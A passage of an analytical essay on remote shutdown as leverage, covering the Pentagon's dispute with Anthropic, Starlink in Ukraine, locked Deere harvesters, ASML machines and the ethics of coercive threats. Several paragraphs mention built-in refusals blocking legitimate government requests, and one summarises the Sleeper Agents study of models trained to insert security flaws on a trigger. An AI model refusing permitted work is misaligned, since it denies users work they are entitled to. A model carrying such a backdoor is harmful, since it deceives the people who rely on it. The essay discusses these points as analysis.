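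The ruling concerned a bank's standard terms for consumers. A bus operator or a hospital that leases machines would have to negotiate its own limits on remote blocking, or find out in court how far the same reasoning applies to it.

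## Shutdown as leverage between companies and governments

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a big enough customer to negotiate its own terms. In 2026 it blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, partly because officials said the company might switch off its Claude models during a military operation. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic tried or planned to do this, and the government later stopped arguing that the company could.

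### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the two sides fell out after the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

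Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

The department held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. That is a reasonable worry for a buyer, since an officer planning an operation needs to know what the tools will do.

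However, the limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested a tighter arrangement in which officials would call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic could then have granted or refused exceptions during an operation, but a refusal would not have stopped the software.

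On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the military's contractors. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

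Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. No domestic company had received the designation before, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

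The government used far more leverage in this dispute than Anthropic did. Anthropic estimated that the government's full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which suggests it was not trying to exploit the department's dependence.

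### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". His main example was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the later appeal ruling, says that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

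Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Axios' *Anthropic* describes an April court filing in which the company said it could neither see nor control Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. After Anthropic hands the model to the department or a main contractor, it can't read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The military version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

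The government offered no evidence against this, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risks of new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

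The evidence that Anthropic could not disable Claude on these systems is therefore strong. It comes from Anthropic's staff, who have an interest in the answer, but the department had strong reason to contradict them and was well placed to do so.

Anthropic can, however, immediately cut off customers who reach Claude through its own servers. In June 2026 it disabled two newer models after the government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

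### The power to design the next version

Anthropic decides how each new Claude behaves and could use that power in several ways. One is to stop supplying new versions. The department's existing copy would work as well as before but would gradually fall behind newer ones.

Suppose a model does 100 units of useful work a month, the best available model improves by 5 units a month, and the department needs six months to change supplier. If the old model stopped working at once, the department would lose 600 units. If it kept working but never improved, the department would fall behind by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 units in successive months, or 75 in all. In this example, withholding updates gives the supplier about an eighth of the leverage that a shutdown would.

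Anthropic could also train a new version to refuse certain tasks. The appeal judges noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The department tests each model on prompts like those it expects to use, so it should discover most such refusals before it relies on a new version.

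A hidden fault would be much harder to find. Government lawyers warned that Anthropic might "poison" a later model so that it failed or misbehaved in use. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the department had not shown why its tests would miss such a fault. But tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

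The risk is therefore technically real, but any AI developer could do the same thing. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it trusted the company. A secret fault would also have given Anthropic no bargaining power, just as Davis Lu's hidden switch gave him none.

### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The law before Judge Lin, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August she ruled that the law covers covert acts, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms.

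The judge also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". She thought this was hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a hostile threat. According to the law firm Jones Walker, her ruling made permanent an earlier temporary order against the government. It did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the other case, says the company never disputed the department's right to choose its contractors.

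That other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could hear it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an armed conflict.

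Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about the model's unpredictability. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department in No. 26-1049. In the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, Katsas took the same approach as he had at the hearing. He held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, whatever the motive.

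Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, and the majority replied that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The ruling is therefore based on Anthropic's power to design later versions and doesn't find that the company could disable the current one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas as saying the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design".

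The majority is right that an army can't use the same model forever. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on this reading nearly any developer could count as a supply chain risk for disagreeing with the department about how to use the developer's product.

Judge Karen Henderson, who had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, made a similar objection in her dissent. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a computer industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of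 their position.

The majority answered on practical grounds that a clean break from Claude is quicker than investigating how every contractor uses it. That is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but a weaker one for calling its maker a security risk.

Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But one valid designation is enough to keep Anthropic's Claude out of the department's systems.

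On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

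### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX clearly does have the power that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. Its Starlink satellites provide internet access to Ukrainian troops, who use it to communicate and fly drones. The company can turn the service on or off for a whole area or for a single terminal.

The best-known incident took place near Crimea in 2022, during a Ukrainian attack with drone boats. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said that Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage there. Musk replied that Starlink had never been on in that area and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk's statement is good evidence that he withheld service, but the incident is not evidence of a shutdown.

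In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. Troops lost contact with one another, and drones watching Russian forces lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The account is fairly credible because it has several sources and specific details, but the people who described the order were anonymous.

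Reuters reported in February 2025 that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied this. A few weeks later he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned the system off, then promised never to do so or to use it as a bargaining chip. The promise helps, but Ukraine still has to consider what would happen if he changed his mind.

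SpaceX has shown that it can block individual terminals. In February 2026, it and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops had been using. Musk and Ukraine's defence minister both confirmed that it had worked. Ukrainians also had to register their terminals or lose service, so their own access came to depend on continued approval.

### The harvesters taken to Chechnya

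In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. CNN reported in May that some had ended up more than 700 miles away in Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely.

The theft is better documented than the remote lock. CNN's account of the lock came from a contact left unnamed for safety reasons, and it didn't explain who sent the command or how. The account is plausible, because modern Deere machines carry modems and GPS, and the dealer could track the stolen ones. But it is only fair evidence that the machines were shut down remotely, and poor evidence of whether the dealer or Deere did it.

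If the account is right, the lock worked much like the lock on a stolen phone. CNN's contact said the thieves were looking for experts to bypass it and could still sell the machines for parts. Nobody seems to have demanded anything in exchange for unlocking them.

The writer Cory Doctorow argued at the time that the case should worry farmers as well as please them, because the same lock would also work on machines that hadn't been stolen. An intruder or a hostile government that gained control of Deere's systems could perhaps stop machines on many farms during a harvest.

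### The chip machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. Its biggest customer for them is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials of this. Neither company has publicly demonstrated the ability, and there are no reports of its use.

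It is also unclear how the shutdown would work. An invader could block a stop command by cutting the factory's connections. A dead-man switch might trigger if an earthquake broke the cables, and the shutdown would stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

An invader would probably struggle to keep the factories running even if they had no remote switch. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they depend on continuous contact with suppliers abroad for materials, parts and software. There is much better evidence for that dependence than for the remote shutdown, though losing the suppliers would stop production more slowly than a switch would.

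A switch can deter an invasion only if the invader knows about it. The people who spoke to Bloomberg might have had that in mind, so their claims warrant some caution.

| Case | Evidence that the holder can shut it down | Evidence that anyone has done so | Evidence of a threat to do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems | Strong evidence that Anthropic can't | None | None |
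| Starlink in Ukraine | Strong | Strong for the 2026 blocking of terminals, moderate for Kherson | Moderate, from anonymous sources; Musk denies it |
| Deere machines in Chechnya | Fair | Fair, from one unnamed contact | None |
| ASML machines in Taiwan | Fair, from unnamed people | None | None in public |

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks tend to grow hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut off its opponents (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American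 and European pressure.

Using a hub this way gives other users a reason to build a substitute. Suppose being cut off would cost a customer $10 million a month, and a replacement would cost $20 million and take six months to install. A cut-off would then cost $80 million in all, so a threat could extract concessions worth up to roughly that much. If the customer had already bought a replacement that could take over in two weeks, a cut-off would cost only about $5 million more. With *q* as the chance of a cut-off, preparing is worthwhile when

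80*q* > 20 + 5*q*,

or when *q* is above about 27%. A customer who put the chance at 5% wouldn't bother. If a threat raised that estimate to 40%, the customer would buy the replacement, and the holder's next threat would be worth very little.

Starlink fits this account fairly well. After the reports of early 2025, Poland, which was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service, said it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Germany was already funding Ukrainian access through Eutelsat, a French satellite company. But Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine that April, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink, and the European Union doesn't expect its own satellite network to be ready until about 2030. SpaceX has so far lost little of its leverage, even though Ukraine wants a substitute.

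The Crimea case also shows a gap in the theory, which is mainly about governments. A company's chief executive withheld service near Crimea, and in doing so decided what a foreign army could do.

Chip-making machines take even longer to replace. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and China has tried to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The export ban explains that effort better than any shutdown switch in Taiwan does, because China already could not buy the machines.

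Vice reported in 2017 that some American farmers were using cracked Deere software from Ukraine as a cheaper substitute, so that they could make repairs the company reserved for its dealers. They were responding to restrictions they met every season, five years before the first report of a stolen harvester being locked. Tracking the stolen machines is also a small example of the panopticon effect, because the connection used to lock them could also show where they were.

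The theory fits the Anthropic dispute least well. Claude wasn't much of a hub, since Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors to choose from. The government also used its legal authority over Anthropic against the company itself, whereas Farrell and Newman describe governments using hubs against foreign opponents. Their account does help explain why the department looked for a more compliant supplier, but it did so because it feared being cut off, not because it had been.

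Fear had the same effect on Ruter and on China's regulator. Ruter began isolating its Yutong buses although nobody had stopped one, and the regulator questioned Nvidia about off-switches that the company said did not exist. The theory would fit more of these cases if its trigger for seeking a substitute were a believable ability to cut someone off, whether or not anyone had used it.

Removing a remote link is much quicker than building a substitute but achieves less. A bus without its SIM card can't receive a bad update overnight, but its operator still needs parts and software repairs from Yutong. The Pentagon's copy of Claude already had no link to Anthropic, but the department still depended on the company for the next version. In both cases, isolating the machine removes the supplier's power to stop it suddenly. The supplier keeps some leverage, but it works more slowly, which gives the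 customer time to find another supplier.

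## When is it wrong to threaten a shutdown?

A customer that can't isolate its machines has to rely on the supplier not to misuse its power to shut them down. Suppose a company has sold 5,000 delivery robots to a group of 100 hospitals. The robots carry medicines, blood samples, meals and linen between wards. The hospitals own the robots and pay $500 a month for each one's software, and the company can stop any robot from its office.

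Over the years the company makes three threats. When the hospitals fall three months behind and owe $7.5 million, it says it will stop the robots unless they pay. When it learns that managers are illegally using the robots' cameras to record staff organising a union, it says it will stop the robots unless the recording ends. Later its founder announces that the robots will stop automatically if anyone dismisses, arrests or kills her.

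### Four acts that people confuse

Having a shutdown switch isn't wrong in itself. A robot whose brakes fail on a ramp needs one. A company that tells its customers about the switch and controls who can use it doesn't wrong them by installing it, even though the company gains some leverage.

Using the switch to stop an immediate danger is also easy to defend. If a robot is about to run into a patient, the company can stop it to prevent the collision without using the shutdown to bargain with the hospital. The company still has to consider whether stopping the robot would do more harm than letting it continue.

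Refusing future service is a normal business practice. When a contract ends, the company can decline to renew it, and the hospitals keep what they have already paid for.

Threatening to disable a working machine is different because the machine is safe, the hospital owns it, and the company would stop it only to get something.

The company could blur the line between refusing service and disabling a machine by designing its robots to need new permission every morning. That design shouldn't turn a threat into a mere refusal. What the hospitals thought they were buying matters more. A hospital that knowingly rented robots by the day has a weaker complaint than one that bought them and learned about the daily permission only when the company threatened to withhold it.

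### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, his account holds that one party coerces another if it sets out to stop them doing something, tells them it will make doing it worse for them, is believed, and succeeds at least partly for that reason. On this account, a secret switch like Davis Lu's coerces nobody, and a threat that the hospitals defy is only attempted coercion. Some philosophers count a defied threat as coercion too, because whether a threat works may depend on the recipient's mood.

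The harder problem is telling a threat from an offer, because both can have the same form. A robber could say "Your money or your life", but so could a company selling a life-saving drug, and either a salesperson or an extortionist could say "Pay us and the robots will run". Nozick compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, "the normal or natural or expected course of events". If the outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. The salesperson is making an offer, because a hospital that turns down a new contract gets no new service, which is normal. But if the company would stop the hospital's own robots in the corridor, it is making a threat, because the hospital would be worse off than normal.

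"Expected" can mean what people predict or what they have a right to expect. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day promises to skip one day's beating if the slave does a particular task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. The robot company could exploit the same ambiguity. If it stopped robots every time a hospital paid late, shutdowns would become predictable, and it could call its demand for payment an offer to restart them.

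Nozick says that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. But it is unclear why preferences should count only when the baselines differ. Michael Gorr argued that they should always count. His view has the odd result that an electricity company coerces a customer by cutting them off for not paying, because the customer would prefer free electricity.

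The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a different objection to the idea of a normal baseline. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but has only made them a less attractive offer. Similarly, the robot company could charge more at the next renewal without threatening anyone.

That changes if the company has prevented the hospitals from going elsewhere. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) argues that offers can coerce too. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a job at a miserable wage while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman compares the offer with the position the islander would be in if the employer weren't interfering. On this view, a robot company that blocks every rival's software and then triples its renewal fee may be coercing the hospitals without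 mentioning a shutdown. Others reply that the coercion lies in the blocking and that the offer merely profits from it. On both views, the company was wrong to block its rivals.

### What the company has a right to do

In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer replaced Nozick's shifting baseline with a moral one. Under his test, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they have a right to be, and it coerces them if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

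The test separates two ways of collecting the $7.5 million. If the company says it will provide no more updates until the hospitals pay, it isn't coercing them, however badly they need the updates, because it no longer owes them any. If it says it will disable robots they own, the threat fails the first part of the test unless the contract gives the company that right. Whether the threat fails the second part depends on whether a hospital can refuse. A hospital with enough porters can, but one that dismissed its porters when the robots arrived may not be able to.

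Edmundson (2010), in *Coercion Redivivus*, calls Wertheimer's test "thoroughly moralized" because both parts require moral judgements, and critics object to this. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer is acting legitimately but does seem to be coercing somebody. The test can also lead to circular arguments. If the company and the hospitals disagree about whether the company may disable the robots, they can't settle the matter by asking whether the threat is coercive, because they would have to settle it before they could apply Wertheimer's test.

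Other philosophers therefore define coercion without moral terms. Scott Anderson, for example, defines it as using a large difference in power to limit what someone else can do. By that definition the company coerces the hospitals even when it is in the right, and we then have to ask whether the coercion is justified. This fits ordinary speech better, but we still have to answer Wertheimer's question about what the company has a right to do, only later in the argument.

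In 2014 a small clinic in Maine lost access to its patients' records when it could no longer afford its software supplier's fees, according to AAPC's *Your Medical Records Vendor Can't Hold Your Records Hostage, OCR Says*. HHS's *May a business associate of a HIPAA covered entity block or terminate*, guidance from 2016, concludes that a supplier breaks US federal privacy rules if it uses a "kill switch" to block a clinic's access to patient information in a payment dispute. A contract allowing the block doesn't settle the matter, because a clinic also breaks the rules if it agrees to terms that stop it from keeping its own records available.

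The guidance interprets rules on health information, so it wouldn't cover a robot's motors. But its reasoning applies quite well to the robot too, because patients depend on the service, the debt can be collected in other ways, and the clinic can't sign away a protection that exists partly for its patients.

### Making someone else responsible

It isn't obvious why a threat would be wrong if nobody carries it out, for example if the hospitals pay and the robots never stop. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, compares a boss who threatens to fire an employee over a late report with one who threatens to slash the employee's tyres. Only the second threat seems wrong, but losing a job is worse than losing four tyres, so the amount of pressure can't explain the difference. The second threat is wrong because the boss may not slash people's tyres, though he may fire them.

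White argues that people who threaten to do wrong hand those they threaten a responsibility they should have kept themselves. The robot company is responsible for not disabling other people's property. When it says that this now depends on whether the hospitals pay, it leaves the hospitals to prevent its misconduct. The hospitals have a complaint as soon as the company makes the threat, even if they pay within the hour or the company is bluffing.

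A threat gives its target some real responsibility for the outcome, even though this is unfair. In White's variation on a mugging, the mugger threatens to shoot a bystander unless you hand over your wallet. If the bystander dies, the mugger is mainly to blame, but others could still reasonably criticise you for keeping the wallet. Likewise, a hospital that refuses to pay and then makes no plan for getting medicines to the wards would share some of the blame.

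The threat over the cameras is easier to defend, because the company is demanding something the managers must do anyway. White considers a similar case, in which someone uses a threat to stop another person from cheating on their spouse. The presumption against threatening to do wrong still applies, but good enough reasons can outweigh it, and the threat should be a last resort. Before making it, the company should ask the managers to stop and, if that fails, report them.

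It would be permissible for the company to report the customer's cameras to the regulator, but offering to keep quiet for money would be blackmail. Blackmail is a problem for any theory that judges a threat only by the act threatened, because blackmailers often threaten to do something legal. If the company said "pay your bills or we'll tell the regulator about the cameras", it would be treating the staff's privacy as something it could sell.

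### Threats that nobody can call off

The hospitals may not believe the company's threat to stop 5,000 robots over unpaid bills, because if they refused to pay, carrying it out would bring in no money by itself and would frighten every other customer. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied threats of this kind, which the person making them would rather not carry out. "We won't fix robots for free" is easy to believe because fixing robots costs money, so the company would refuse to do it for free anyway.

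Someone can make a threat believable, even if carrying it out would harm them too, by giving up the power to back down. Schelling calls this commitment and compares it to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", under which responsibility depends on who could still have prevented an accident. A driver who speeds up until they can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to give way to avoid a crash.

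A dead-man switch does the same for the founder. Her board might doubt that she would order a shutdown from a prison cell, or that her staff would obey. If the robots stop unless she logs in every week, her resolve no longer matters. The threat is just as strong after her death, because she can't relent.

She also can't relent when she should. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed, both sides would usually like to undo the commitment, though they may disagree about how. If the board dismisses her anyway, stopping the robots achieves nothing. An override would help, but if the board knows about it, the board can dismiss her and expect her to use it, so any safeguard that lets her change her mind weakens the threat.

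The switch may also fire by mistake. Schelling's examples are a gun that goes off before a burglar can surrender and a guard dog that bites a harmless passer-by. In simplified form, if G is what the threat gains when it works, L is what its maker loses if it goes off by accident, and *e* is the chance of an accident, the threat is worth making only when

(1 − *e*)·G > *e*·L.

Suppose the founder has a one-in-a-thousand chance each week of failing to log in for an innocent reason, such as an operation or a lost phone. The chance of a mistaken shutdown is then about 5% in a year and 41% over ten years. Because L includes only her own losses, the switch may look worthwhile to her even when it would do the patients far more harm than good.

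Software also can't determine whether her removal was just. As Schelling says, a precise threat has to depend on visible events, and it may end up attached to something unimportant in itself. The switch can detect a missing login or a closed account, but it would stop the robots just the same after a political arrest, an honest fraud investigation, or a retirement after which everyone forgot about the code.

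To make a threat believable without such extremes, Schelling advises dividing it into smaller ones. A foreign aid donor can answer each small misuse with a small cut, and after one or two cuts the recipient believes that further misuse will bring more. The company could treat late bills this way, withdrawing minor features for the first missed month and more for the second. But this works only if both the offence and the penalty can be divided, and dismissing, arresting or killing a founder can't be.

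She could also make a vaguer threat by saying that nobody knows how long the robots would keep running without her. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance, and it can be believable because nobody fully controls the outcome. If her claim is true, it may be a useful warning, and the board should train somebody else quickly. If she has kept colleagues away from the system so that the claim stays true, she has done much the same thing as coding a dead-man switch.

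### The founder's three reasons

Being dismissed is the founder's weakest reason for the switch. A board normally has the right to replace the head of a company, and she can sue if she thinks it acted unlawfully. If she threatens to shut down the robots to keep her job, she wrongs the board in the way White describes, and her threat endangers patients who have no say in who runs the company.

She has a better argument here, because a government that wants control of the robots might arrest her on invented charges. But a switch that triggers on every arrest also protects her if she has committed fraud, and no legal system could accept that hospitals will stop working properly whenever the police detain a particular person.

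Murder is different, because nobody has a right to kill her and deterring a killer is a good aim. But the switch deters only killers who want the hospitals' robots to keep running, and it gives anyone who wants to harm the hospitals a new reason to kill her.

Even if the switch helps protect her, it puts many other people at risk. Suppose she has a 1% chance of being murdered each year and the switch halves it, which saves 0.005 lives a year on average. If a sudden shutdown of all 5,000 robots would lead to three deaths, and there is a 5% chance of a mistaken shutdown each year, the switch would take an average of 0.15 lives a year, 30 times as many as it saved. These figures are invented, but the switch would save more lives than it took only if she were in extraordinary danger or the robots were nearly useless. If she fears for her life, she could arrange for the evidence against her enemies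 to be released when she dies, which would threaten the people she is afraid of without interrupting the delivery of medicines.

### Patients and the comparison with strikes

A company can wrong patients by threatening to shut down machines they depend on over an unpaid bill, even if it is fully entitled to the money, because the patients don't owe the debt and can't pay it.

Hospital strikes raise a similar problem, because strikers also put pressure on an employer through people outside the dispute. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, calls a service essential if interrupting it would endanger the life, personal safety or health of some or all of the population, and this includes hospitals. Governments may restrict or ban strikes there, but the organisation expects workers who lose the right to strike to get quick and impartial arbitration.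 A robot company that gives up the right to stop its robots could reasonably ask for something similar, such as a fast way to recover unpaid bills.

A company that refuses to supply next month's software is withholding its own work, much as striking nurses do. Disabling robots that the hospitals own is more like nurses locking the medicine cupboard when they walk out. Strikers also lose their wages, which gives them a reason to settle. The company loses much less from disabling the robots if the hospitals still owe monthly fees, so it has less reason to settle.

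Writers on doctors' strikes have borrowed some of their tests from the ethics of war. One is necessity, which requires that milder methods have failed or would clearly fail. A company whose hospital customers haven't paid will rarely pass this test, because it can sue, charge interest and refuse to sell them anything more. If the hospitals are bankrupt, a shutdown would mostly help the company get paid ahead of other creditors. Another test is proportion, which compares the harm with what is at stake. Here the company would be risking patients' deaths, which can't be undone, over a late payment that interest could make up for.

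Warning gives a hospital time to prepare, but that may not be enough. US law requires a union to give a hospital at least ten days' written notice of a strike, including its date and time. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner studied nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004, when this rule was already in force, and found that deaths in hospital rose by about 18% among patients admitted during a strike. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't. Nurses do far more for patients than delivery robots do, so the figure doesn't apply to a robot shutdown, but it is a good reason not to assume that notice and substitutes will prevent all harm.

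An automatic switch can't warn the hospitals that the founder is about to be murdered. It could wait ten days after her last login before shutting the machines down, which would help the hospitals prepare. But the delay would also give the board time to find and remove the code, which would weaken her threat.

The most useful idea from strike law is minimum service, under which strikers keep the most urgent work going. Suppose each robot makes 40 deliveries a day, so a hospital with 50 robots gets 2,000, of which 2% are urgent. Five robots could easily handle those 40 urgent deliveries. If making each of the other 1,960 deliveries by hand costs an extra $3, shutting down the remaining 45 robots would cost each hospital $5,880 a day and the whole group $588,000. Within 13 days the group would have spent more than the $7.5 million it owes.

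The company would therefore keep nearly all its financial pressure while the urgent medicines kept moving. Stopping the last five robots too would mainly add danger to patients, and it would be hard to believe that the company hadn't intended to use that danger as leverage.

Minimum service has limits, however. Porters who carry linen aren't available to move patients, and clean sheets become urgent when a ward runs out of them. The International Labour Organization accepts that a service can become essential if a strike goes on long enough. It also recommends that unions and employers agree on the minimum, with an independent body to settle disagreements, so the company shouldn't decide alone which deliveries count as urgent. The remaining pressure could also make the hospitals pay a bill they don't owe. The German court objected to blocking leased batteries for the same reason.

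### The company's best reply

Strike rules assume that the service is good for the public and that stopping it causes the harm. The company can reply that continuing may also harm people outside the dispute. While the robots run, managers are using the company's product to spy on staff who never agreed to it. A court might take a year to stop the managers, and if the company has to keep the service going until then, it has to keep helping them do something illegal.

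This is a strong argument for stopping the recording but a much weaker one for stopping the deliveries. The company may be able to let the robots steer by their cameras while preventing anyone from saving or sending the pictures. That would protect the staff, keep the medicines moving and require no bargaining, because the company would only be refusing to take part in the spying. If its engineers can't separate the two functions, the company has to weigh the harm of more spying against the harm of missed deliveries, and there is no obvious unit for comparing them.

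We can check whether the company is sincere by asking what would make it restart the robots. If the recording has to end first, the company is plausibly trying to protect the staff. If it would restart them for a higher fee while the recording continues, it is using the staff as an excuse.

The company may also be wrong about the law. Managers might say the cameras are there to catch thieves, and the two sides could disagree about what the law allows, as the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether existing law was enough to limit surveillance. Blocking the recording is a fairly safe response to that uncertainty, since a hospital can usually manage without the pictures until a regulator decides. A shutdown is riskier because it could make a patient miss a dose of medicine, which the hospital can't undo.

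The same reply sometimes applies to unpaid bills. A company that has run out of money can't fix security flaws, and robots with known flaws may become dangerous. It would then be right to withdraw each type of robot once there is evidence that it has become unsafe, but not to withdraw them all on the day the bill is due.

If the founder says her successors would remove the robots' safety checks, she should build a switch that stops a robot when somebody removes them. A switch that monitors her own account protects her position even if her successors are more careful than she was.

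### Where the moral views part

On a contractual view, whether a shutdown is wrong depends on what the parties fairly agreed. On a rights-based view, it depends on what the company may do to each person affected, including those who agreed to nothing. On a consequentialist view, it depends on how the overall results compare, counting mistakes and how people will behave afterwards.

| Act | Contractual view | Rights-based view | Consequentialist view |
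|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a robot that is about to hit someone | Right, since any sensible contract would allow it | Right | Right if continuing would do more harm |
| Stopping robots over unpaid bills | Depends on the contract and whether its terms are fair | Wrong if it disables the hospitals' property without their consent or endangers patients | Usually wrong without notice and minimum service |
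| Blocking illegal recording | Right if the contract limits how customers use the robots; less clear if it doesn't | Right, because the company may refuse to take part | Probably right, because it does little harm |
| Stopping robots automatically if the founder goes | Could be allowed if the hospitals knowingly accepted it | Wrong, because patients didn't accept it | Almost always wrong |

On all three views, it is wrong to fit a secret switch for leverage. The hospitals haven't agreed to it, it interferes with their property, and, like Lu's switch, it can only do damage.

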